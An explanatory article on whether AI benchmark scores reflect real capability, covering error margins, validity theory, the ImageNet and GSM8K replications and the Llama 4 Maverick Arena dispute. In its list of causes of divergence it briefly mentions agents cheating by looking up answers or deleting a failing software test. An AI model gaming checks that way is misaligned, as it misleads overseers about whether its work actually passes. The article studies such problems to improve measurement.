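# Benchmark scores and AI capability: ten cases of checking a score by another measurement

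## What a benchmark score is evidence of

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a fixed scoring rule, that researchers use to compare AI systems. A typical benchmark for a language model has a few hundred or a few thousand questions, an answer key and a rule that turns the model's answers into one percentage. Developers run benchmarks while they build a model and advertise the scores when they release it. Regulators also rely on benchmarks. The European Union's AI Act uses them to help decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk, according to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies.

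Most people who read a benchmark score care less about the particular questions than about a capability, meaning what a system can do across a whole class of tasks, most of which nobody will ever test. A software company, for example, looks at a score on 500 programming exercises to judge how well the model would write other programs. How well the score supports that judgment depends on how the test's makers chose the exercises, how they marked the answers and what the model had seen before. One way to find out is a cross-check, a second measurement of the same capability by a method whose errors have different causes.

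### The parts of a test

In the simplest case, a tester gives a model a question, and a grader decides whether the answer counts as correct. The grader may be an answer key, a program, a person or another model. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the trade-offs. Programs grade quickly, cheaply and consistently, but they can reject a valid answer that doesn't match the expected pattern. Models can grade free-form text, but testers need to calibrate them against human judgement. Expert grading is the standard for quality, but it is slow and expensive.

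A score also depends on the scoring rule, because a model's answers vary from one attempt to the next. A model that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row about 42% of the time, and at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time. Either figure could appear in a results table as the model's success rate.

Many newer benchmarks test agents. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or web browser and choosing each step itself. The software around the model, called a harness, gives it tools, instructions and a budget. An agent's score therefore reflects the model and the harness together, as Anthropic points out, and changing the harness can change the score even when the model stays the same.

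Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through instructions, tools, computing time or extra training. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies. It warns that too little elicitation hides abilities the model has, while too much adjustment to the test's own questions inflates the score. Testers should therefore tune their instructions on one set of items and report results on another.

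Some studies measure people who use a model. These are often randomised trials, which randomly assign people or tasks to a group with the AI or a group without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if their results differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the AI.

### From right answers to a capability

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, separate a measurement from its interpretation and from the claim someone bases on it. Their example is a system that solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The measurement is 75% accuracy. Someone might interpret it as proficiency in competition-level algebra, and then claim that the system can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human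 expert. Both claims rest on the same score, but the textbook claim is fairly close to the evidence, while the claim about expert reasoning needs much more support.

Concluding from a model's correct answers on a benchmark that it can do a kind of work requires several assumptions. The grader must have marked the answers correctly, and the model must have reached them by means that would also work on new questions. The benchmark's questions must represent the larger pool they came from. That pool must represent the work, and the test conditions must resemble those in which people will use the system. The later assumptions can fail even when the earlier ones hold. For example, a model may truly solve most bar exam questions, but lawyers do not spend their working days answering them. Eriksson and colleagues take this objection from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor.

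Nobody can avoid these steps by testing every case. Adding two ten-digit numbers is a very narrow capability, yet it covers about 80 billion billion pairs, and checking a million pairs a second would take more than two and a half million years. For repairing software or advising patients, nobody could even list the tasks, because most of them do not exist yet.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* independent questions correctly, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, the standard error is about 1.8 points and the margin is about 3.5 points, so the data are compatible with a true rate from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving the margin takes four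 times as many questions. The margin is wider for the gap between two models, at about five points if both score around 80% on these 500 questions and only their overall scores are compared. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which usually narrows the margin because the same questions tend to be hard for different models.

A perfect score also leaves some uncertainty about the failure rate. A system that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of passing 300 randomly chosen tasks without a failure, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. At the usual 95% confidence level, then, 300 successes out of 300 are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%, or about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

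These margins assume independent questions, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that allowing for the grouping raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

A score's margin of error also depends on which accuracy is being estimated. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The uncertainty is larger for the wider set, so a difference between two AI models can be reliable on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general. Statistical models that pool results can narrow the interval, but they require further assumptions.

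All of this holds only for tasks from the same pool. A perfect score on three hundred examination questions puts no limit on how often a model might fail on questions that patients type on their phones, and neither would a perfect score on a larger set of examination questions.

### Why scores and capabilities diverge

Seven causes account for most of the divergence between a score and the capability behind it:

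- Contamination, the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data, lets a model repeat answers that it could not have worked out.
- A faulty grader marks right answers wrong or wrong answers right.
- Unrepresentative tasks leave out difficulties that the real work contains, or include clues that it lacks.
- Selective reporting occurs when a developer publishes the favourable tests, settings or versions of a model and leaves out the others.
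- Cheating earns the marks without the work, as when an agent looks up the answers online or deletes a software test that its code fails.
- Weak elicitation keeps a score below what the model could achieve with better instructions, better tools or more computing time.
- People may use a model differently from the test, for instance by giving it less information than a written test question contains.

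Contamination and cheating usually push scores up, and weak elicitation pushes them down. A faulty grader can push them in either direction. An Anthropic guide describes a flight-booking task on which the company's model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected solution, and the benchmark recorded a failure. According to the guide, when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the most likely explanation is that the task is broken.

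Two cases collected by Eriksson and colleagues show how researchers tell such errors from real ability. In 2023 Narayanan and Kapoor tested GPT-4 on problems rated easy on Codeforces, a programming contest site. It regularly solved problems added before 5 September 2021 but none added later. In the other case, an image classifier that appeared to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays was picking out the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images with drains. Neither error was visible in the original score, and researchers found both by comparing it with results on tests where memorised answers or chest drains could not help the model.

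### Kinds of validity

Psychologists met this problem long before language models existed, because they too wanted to measure things they could not observe directly. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as a postulated attribute, such as anxiety, that test performance is supposed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures.

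A test has criterion validity if its scores predict a separately measured outcome that the user cares about. Cronbach and Meehl remark that an employer has no interest in whether an applicant can manipulate blocks, but the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about. Construct validity becomes the issue when no single outcome or defined set of questions adequately captures the attribute being measured.

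Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, added two requirements. A test has convergent validity if its results agree with those of independent methods of measuring the same attribute. It has discriminant validity if its results do not agree too closely with those of tests of supposedly different attributes. They argued that every test result reflects both the attribute and the method used to measure it. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the same classmates' ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. (A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.) The ratings mostly reflected what classmates thought of a child in general.

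Two multiple-choice benchmarks may likewise agree because both reward skill at multiple choice. Discriminant validity is also a problem for AI benchmarks. Eriksson and colleagues cite a finding by Ren and colleagues that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks correlate closely with models' general capabilities. A developer could therefore present a gain in capability as a gain in safety.

A theory of how the attribute relates to other things ties these checks together. Cronbach and Meehl call this theory a nomological network, a set of laws, some of them only statistical, that link constructs to one another and to observations. Temperature is their clearest example. The concept began as the feeling that some objects are hotter than others, and people first trusted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more consistent than touch, melting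 points measured with it turned out to be regular, and a theory of heat explained why mercury expands. These findings gave people better reason to trust the thermometer than touch, which became only a rough guide to temperature.

The thermometer's history shows why a cross-check should not be treated as the truth by which to judge a benchmark. When two tests of the same construct disagree, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and it takes further investigation to find out which. Cronbach and Meehl also discuss coaching pupils for a test, which is similar to training models towards a benchmark. If coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, the test is still measuring something real, but it is a poor measure if only the score improves.

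### How much validation benchmarks receive

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how far the makers of language-model benchmarks meet these standards in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, filtered them by keyword and with a language model, and gave the remaining papers to 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445 benchmarks.

| What the reviewers found | Share |
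|---|---|
| Paper defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% of benchmarks |
| Definition is contested | 47.8% of those definitions |
| Paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% of benchmarks |
| Paper compares results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% of benchmarks |
| Paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% of benchmarks |
| Benchmark reuses data from earlier benchmarks or human exams | 38.2% of benchmarks |
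| Authors chose items only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% of benchmarks |
| Authors chose items partly for that reason | a further 27.0% |

Bean and colleagues observe that exams that forbid calculators use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark built from such exams would therefore not predict how well a model handles awkward numbers.

The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and when reviewers coded 46 of the papers a second time, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). It also counts only what authors did and wrote down, so it does not show that their scores mislead. A benchmark with no argument for its validity may still be a good one, but its users have less reason to think so. A comparison with realistic conditions would help them most, and fewer than a third of the papers offer one.

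Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for a more demanding standard. A researcher who wants to say that a model can reason should first write down which tasks make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other capabilities. Each task then needs its own validated benchmark. The researcher combines these benchmarks and checks whether scores correlate across many models as the theory predicts. For example, reasoning scores should rise with scores for working memory and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. If the results conflict with the theory, either the benchmarks or the theory must change, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

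Freiesleben starts from a theory of human minds, and one objection is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in a language model. He accepts that the network may need revision, but replies that readers will understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense whatever researchers intend. A second objection, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, is that no amount of correlation shows that an attribute exists and causes the scores. Freiesleben answers that matching correlations are at least necessary and give some justification for using the word.

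The argument is persuasive for broad terms such as "reasoning" or "intelligence". It is weaker when the claim concerns something observable, such as whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's fix to their software, because a researcher can ask them. Salaudeen and colleagues make the related point that a test too narrow to support a claim about reasoning may still support a more modest one.

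### Why a second test needs different errors

Suppose an evaluator thinks it 50% likely that a model has some capability. A capable model would pass a certain test with probability 0.9, and an incapable one would pass with probability 0.45, because some of the answers have leaked into training data. If the model passes, the probability that it is capable rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.45), or 67%. A pass is twice as likely from a capable model as from an incapable one, so the odds that the model is capable move from 1:1 to 2:1.

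Now the evaluator gives a second test with the same leak. In the extreme case, every model that passed the first test also passes the second, whether or not it is capable. The second pass is then equally likely under either hypothesis, so the probability that the model is capable stays at 67%. An evaluator who treated five such passes as independent evidence would double the odds five times, to 32:1, and would be 97% confident when the evidence supports only 67%.

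A pass on new material is stronger evidence of capability, because an incapable model has no leaked answers to draw on. Suppose a capable model passes with probability 0.9 and an incapable one with probability 0.1. A pass is then nine times as likely from a capable model, so it raises the odds that the model is capable from 2:1 to 18:1, and the probability from about 67% to about 95%. A failure would lower the probability from about 67% to about 18%.

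Campbell and Fiske wrote that independence is a matter of degree, and most real cases lie between full independence and none. If the new test shared part of the leak, so that an incapable model passed it with probability 0.6, a pass would raise the evaluator's belief that the model is capable to only 75%.

Keeping the questions secret is one way to prevent contamination. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a hidden test would still share the public test's errors if it used the same faulty grader or the same unrepresentative kind of question.

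## Image recognition and school arithmetic: writing new questions of the same kind

The most direct way to check a benchmark score is to write new questions by the same method and give them to the same models. The models have not been trained or tuned on the new questions, so a lower score may mean that they had memorised answers to the original questions or that developers had tuned them too closely to the benchmark. It may also mean that the new questions are harder. Researchers have made this comparison for image recognition and school arithmetic, and in both cases much of the dispute is over which explanation is right.

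### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a model assigns photographs to 1,000 categories. By 2019 researchers had competed on it for almost ten years, and they commonly adjusted their models to score best on its fixed set of test images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to find out whether models would score as well on it.

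The researchers followed the original procedure closely, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period. Paid workers then looked at grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it became its selection frequency. The researchers mixed original test images into the grids to measure their frequencies too, then picked 10,000 new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies.

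Every model did worse on the new images, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Sampling error could account for only about one point. The ranking hardly changed. The model in first place moved to third and the one in fourth moved to first, while those in 21st, 30th and 64th kept their places. A straight line predicted the new scores well: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2.

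The slope of that line was 1.11, so each extra point on the old test corresponded to 1.11 points on the new one. The newest models therefore lost slightly less than older ones. If years of tuning to the old images had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they had been tuned the most. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder for the models, although they could not rule out a form of tuning that inflated every score equally.

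The researchers also built two more correctly labelled test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that more of the workers had selected. Average accuracy was 11.8 points below the original on their first new set, 3.2 points below on the second and 2.1 points above on the third. The choice of images therefore moved the score by about 14 points, roughly the whole range among the neural networks developed since AlexNet. Selection frequency cannot fully explain the fall on the first set, because workers had selected its images about as often as the original ones (0.73 against 0.71). On CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark that the researchers also rebuilt, people did about as well on the new images that the models found hardest as on the old ones.

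### Level and order

A score can be right or wrong as a percentage, which someone may read as the share of similar tasks the model would get right, and as a way to rank the model against others. On ImageNet, the percentage depended heavily on details of how the researchers chose the images, but the ranking did not.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple mathematical illustration of how this can happen. Suppose each image has a difficulty τ, each model has a skill *s*, and the probability of a correct answer is Φ(*s* − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. If the difficulties in a test are normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², a model's accuracy is

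Φ((*s* − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

Raising the mean difficulty μ lowers every score, but a more skilled model always scores higher than a less skilled one. For example, suppose σ is 1 and two models have skills of 1.4 and 1.0. They score 84% and 76% when μ is 0, and 74% and 64% when μ is 0.5.

The models keep the same order on the new test because each is described by a single skill number on both tests. If the weaker model had memorised some of the old answers, raising its effective skill on the old test from 1.0 to 1.5, it would score 86% there and appear to be the better model. It would still score 64% on the new test, ten points behind the other model.

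### GSM8K and its replacement questions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic word problems. Solving them takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, but the largest models of the time did poorly. By mid-2024 the best models scored over 95%. Many people took this as evidence that language models could reason mathematically, although the problems were public and so could have been in the models' training data.

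For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, at the data company Scale AI. Writers saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote an original one with that number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each new problem independently, and the researchers discarded those with differing answers. They then removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

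The two sets were very similar in difficulty. Nineteen people tried to pick out a new problem from among four old ones and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. Another fourteen people solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 new ones. Two language models trained only on data from before GSM8K's publication also did about equally well on both sets, although they could solve few of the problems.

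| Model family | Change from GSM8K to GSM1k, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Yi | −8.0 to −3.5 |
| Phi | −6.3 to −1.1 |
| Llama 3 | −6.2 to −1.1 |
| Mistral | −3.5 to +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | −0.9 to +1.2 |
| Claude | −0.9 to +2.2 |
| Gemini | −0.6 to +3.8 |

On tests of this size, chance alone often produces gaps of up to about four points for a model that scores near 50%, and a little over two points for one near 90%, so the small changes in the table mean little individually. Scores fell for nearly every Phi and Mistral model, which is stronger evidence. These models could still do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost 6.3 points but solved half of the new problems.

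The gaps also depended on the worked examples in the prompt. With a different set, Llama 3 8B Instruct's drop shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3, while the drop for an April 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 0.5 to 3.5. The finding that leading models' scores did not drop is therefore less certain than it appears from the table.

To look for memorisation, Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, character by character. This is less direct than prompting a model for remembered answers. Models that assigned the text a higher probability tended to lose more on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of 0.36. (The abstract gives 0.36 as the square of the correlation, which would make the correlation 0.6.) But the Llemma models lost almost nothing, although they assigned the text a high probability and a few GSM8K problems had entered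 their training data. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B lost 7.2 points despite assigning the text a relatively low probability. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training rewarded the right solution steps for GSM8K problems without including the problems.

Math-Shepherd and Claude 3 Opus also switched places in this test. Math-Shepherd scored higher on GSM8K, 82.6% to 80.2%, but lower on GSM1k, 75.4% to 82.4%.

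### Changing the names, the numbers and the story

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) altered existing problems instead of writing new ones. The researchers, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled each template in 50 ways. They tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 problems. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a clause that sounds relevant but should not affect the answer.

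In one altered problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are slightly small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis, because the small ones still count, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

| Model | 100 original problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
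| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B (instruction-tuned) | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |

Changing only the names had little effect on scores, and changing the numbers had more. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores far more, and they stayed low even when the prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that language models imitate solution steps from their training data and do not truly reason.

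### Whether new numbers lowered the scores

Critics first attacked the statistics. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a 2025 blog post by Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov, compared each model's score on the 100 originals with its average on the variants. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not statistically significant. Three models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Two of those four results look doubtful because of apparent duplicates in the original results table. For both Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, the table gives the base version the same GSM-Symbolic score as the instruction-tuned version, although the two versions differ by 13 points or more on the original problems.

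Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers could be larger than the originals. One original problem involves 62 toys, but its template allows only numbers from 100 to 500. They estimated that addition errors caused by the larger numbers would by themselves lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by about 4.5 points; its total drop on GSM-Symbolic was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, they estimated that these errors would lower the score by less than one point.

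In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the differences are not significant on their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it again when only the names change, so success should not vary like a series of coin tosses. They also report that models such as Gemma 2 9B make few errors with numbers of this size. The first argument is somewhat persuasive for renamed problems, where the arithmetic stays the same, but it does not establish that average scores fell.

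Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again with a method that allows for the shared templates. Only eight showed a significant change, and Gemma 7B was not among them. The numbers in the questions were indeed larger across the whole set, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight models.

However, a result that is not significant does not rule out a real fall in scores. With 100 original questions, a score of 85% has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so this design would often miss a real fall of five points. GSM1k is better evidence because it compares two sets of over 1,000 questions each, with answers of similar size. Phi-2 did significantly worse in all of these analyses. Długosz and colleagues found that its loss on GSM-Symbolic disappeared when it wrote a program to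 do the sums, which suggests weak arithmetic. Weak arithmetic cannot easily explain its loss on GSM1k, so Phi-2 may have had trouble with large numbers and also have been overfitted to GSM8K.

### What an irrelevant clause tests

Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that all 25 models did significantly worse when problems included irrelevant clauses, so the statistical objection does not apply to this result. The dispute is over what the lower scores measure. School problems normally contain only the information needed to solve them, so a solver may reasonably assume that an extra number is meant to be used.

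*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested this idea on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones and GPT-5.5 judged whether the added clause in each was irrelevant. Only 117 passed. One rejected clause said that three of a player's baskets were later confirmed as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could well change a points total. The models' scores fell about as much on the full set as in the original study, but on the 117 problems that passed they fell by only 0 to 2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

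This is good evidence that ambiguity can produce a large fall, but it does not show that ambiguity caused all of the fall in 2024. GPT-5.5 accepted 12% of the clauses, while a second AI judge accepted 36%. A language model judge may also have removed clauses that mislead language models but not people. Some of the original errors are hard to attribute to ambiguity. One problem was about what a shopper should pay now and included a remark that prices were 10% lower last year, but o1-preview used last year's prices.

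Scores from people on the same problems would help settle the matter. Mirzadeh and colleagues expect that a pupil who understood the mathematics would not be confused by a change of name, but they report no test of pupils. Ivanova and colleagues point out that people also make mistakes when the numbers change. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) used a suitable design for combinatorics problems. It divided 35 Ukrainian participants aged 13 to 18 into five groups and gave each group a different pack of 25 problems, with the reworded versions spread evenly across the packs. Using the same design with the kiwi problem and others like it would show how many pupils subtract the smaller kiwis.

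### How newer models do

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and later results are much better. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, in increasing strength, to the 100 problems Apple used. Only GPT-4o-mini, one of the 2024 models, collapsed when the changes added distracting context. Together with the results for Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, this suggests that little of the gap remains for strong models on school arithmetic, at least when the added clause is clearly irrelevant.

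Models still differ on harder problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school pupils, in 13 ways. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Models with downloadable weights lost far more, and some, including Qwen3, fell to 0% on certain alterations. All the models did fairly well when the changes only substituted words. The worst failures came when the benchmark distorted the syntax or encoded the text visually, so they may be due more to trouble reading the problems than to trouble with the mathematics.

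Test makers can also keep replacing the questions. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a method that generates new variants of GSM8K problems for every test run while keeping the answers the same, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak.

### When rankings can be trusted

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt has made the fullest case for relying on how benchmarks rank models rather than on the scores themselves, most recently in his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026). He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests Instead* (2025) summarises his argument that open competition on fixed tests gave researchers a shared way to compare methods, and that the resulting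 rankings often held on new datasets and tasks even though the scores did not. His leading example is the rebuilt ImageNet test, and later studies found stable rankings under many other changes of data.

The position paper accepts this for models trained on the same data and compared on related tasks. ImageNet's competitors largely met that condition, since they normally trained on the same set of images. Developers of language models choose their own training data, and some include far more material resembling the test than others. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo cites work by Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt showing that this difference distorts rankings between model families even when nobody has cheated. Math-Shepherd's lead over Claude 3 Opus on GSM8K may be an example.

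Koyejo compares a benchmark to a compass if it ranks models correctly, and to a certificate if the level of its scores can be trusted. A developer choosing between two versions of a model mainly needs the correct ranking, and a mistake may waste one round of training. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe enough for some use needs a trustworthy level, because the best of several models may still not be good enough, and other people suffer the consequences if it fails.

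Rankings also stop being informative when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models' scores are too high and too close together to distinguish them. Koyejo cites a 2026 finding that close to half of widely used benchmarks are saturated. GSM8K, for example, has 1,319 test questions. If one model scores 95% and another 96%, and only the overall scores are compared, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.6 points, so the second model's lead may be due to chance.

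## Chatbot Arena and Llama 4: comparing the tested model with the released one

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks language models by popular vote. Visitors write the questions and decide which answer is better, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. It opened in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Arena rating for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but the rated version was not the one people could download. The Arena then ran the same kind of vote on the released version, so the two could be compared.

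### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees two answers, labelled only A and B. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor may continue the conversation before choosing one of the answers, declaring a tie or rejecting both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot sway the voter. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) report in *Chatbot Arena* that about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000 votes by January 2024. They found that these votes agreed well with expert raters' judgements.

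A simple win rate would favour models that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model that gives each competitor a strength ξ. The probability that model A beats model B is

1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The site's software finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and rescales them into ratings *R* like those in chess. The probability that model A beats model B is 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)). Leaving ties aside, a model rated 100 points above another should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%, of their contests. Adding the same number to every rating would not change these probabilities, so the ratings only compare models with one another and do not measure an absolute level of ability.

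### Two versions of Maverick

Meta announced that an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored 1417 on the Arena, placing it second. Testers soon reported that the model did noticeably worse on other platforms, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which it consistently gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. The released version ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it.

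The Arena said Meta should have made clear that the tested model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". According to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with many versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Heise also notes that no rule specifically forbade customised versions and that Meta had labelled the model as experimental. But Meta had not told readers that the rating belonged to a different model from the one they could download.

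Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users saw to services that had not yet set up the new model properly. That could explain some poor early results elsewhere, but not why Meta submitted a different version to the Arena.

The fall of 30 places exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models have nearly equal ratings. The released Maverick was also fairly strong by other measures. It ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick*.

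### Allowing for length and formatting

Voters tend to prefer long, formatted answers like those of the experimental version. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group then running the site, introduced a correction for this called style control. It adds four features of the answers to the Bradley-Terry calculation: length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. For each feature, the calculation takes the difference between the two answers' values and divides it by the sum of those values. A difference of 20 tokens (the word fragments that models process) therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

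The calculation then estimates how much each feature helps an answer win, and the models' ratings reflect what is left. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Some models moved a long way in the August 2024 ranking:

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
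|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Style control can also remove too much. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and better, and the calculation may count part of that improvement as style. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials to separate the two effects.

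With style control on, the experimental Maverick fell only from second place to fifth. Length and formatting therefore seem to explain a small part of its lead over the released version. The rest may come from answers with better content, or from features that style control left out. The Arena later tried adding emoji and tone to its list of style features.

### Publishing the best of 27 results

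Meta had also tested many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about two million Arena contests and identified 27 private variants from Meta before the Llama 4 release, compared with ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Developers could see their variants' scores without having to publish them. The paper discloses that more than half of its authors worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site.

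Choosing the best result inflates a rating even when all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the true rating plus a random error, and the developer publishes the result with the largest error. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error *s*, the expected value of the largest of *N* errors is

*s* × *N* ∫ *z* φ(*z*) Φ(*z*)^(*N*−1) d*z*,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative distribution function. This comes to 0.56*s* for two variants, 1.54*s* for ten and 2.0*s* for 27. A single test is as likely to come out too low as too high, but the chance that all 27 come out too low is about one in 134 million.

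The size of this effect in rating points depends on the number of votes. Between evenly matched models, one percentage point of win rate corresponds to about seven rating points. With 1,000 votes per variant, the standard error of the win rate is 1.6 percentage points, or about 11 rating points, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally strong variants would be rated about 22 points too high. With 3,000 votes, the excess would be about 13 points.

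Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. As the Arena objected, the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. But a developer can benefit from this noise if it is allowed to discard the lower score. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, a gap somewhat larger than chance would usually produce.

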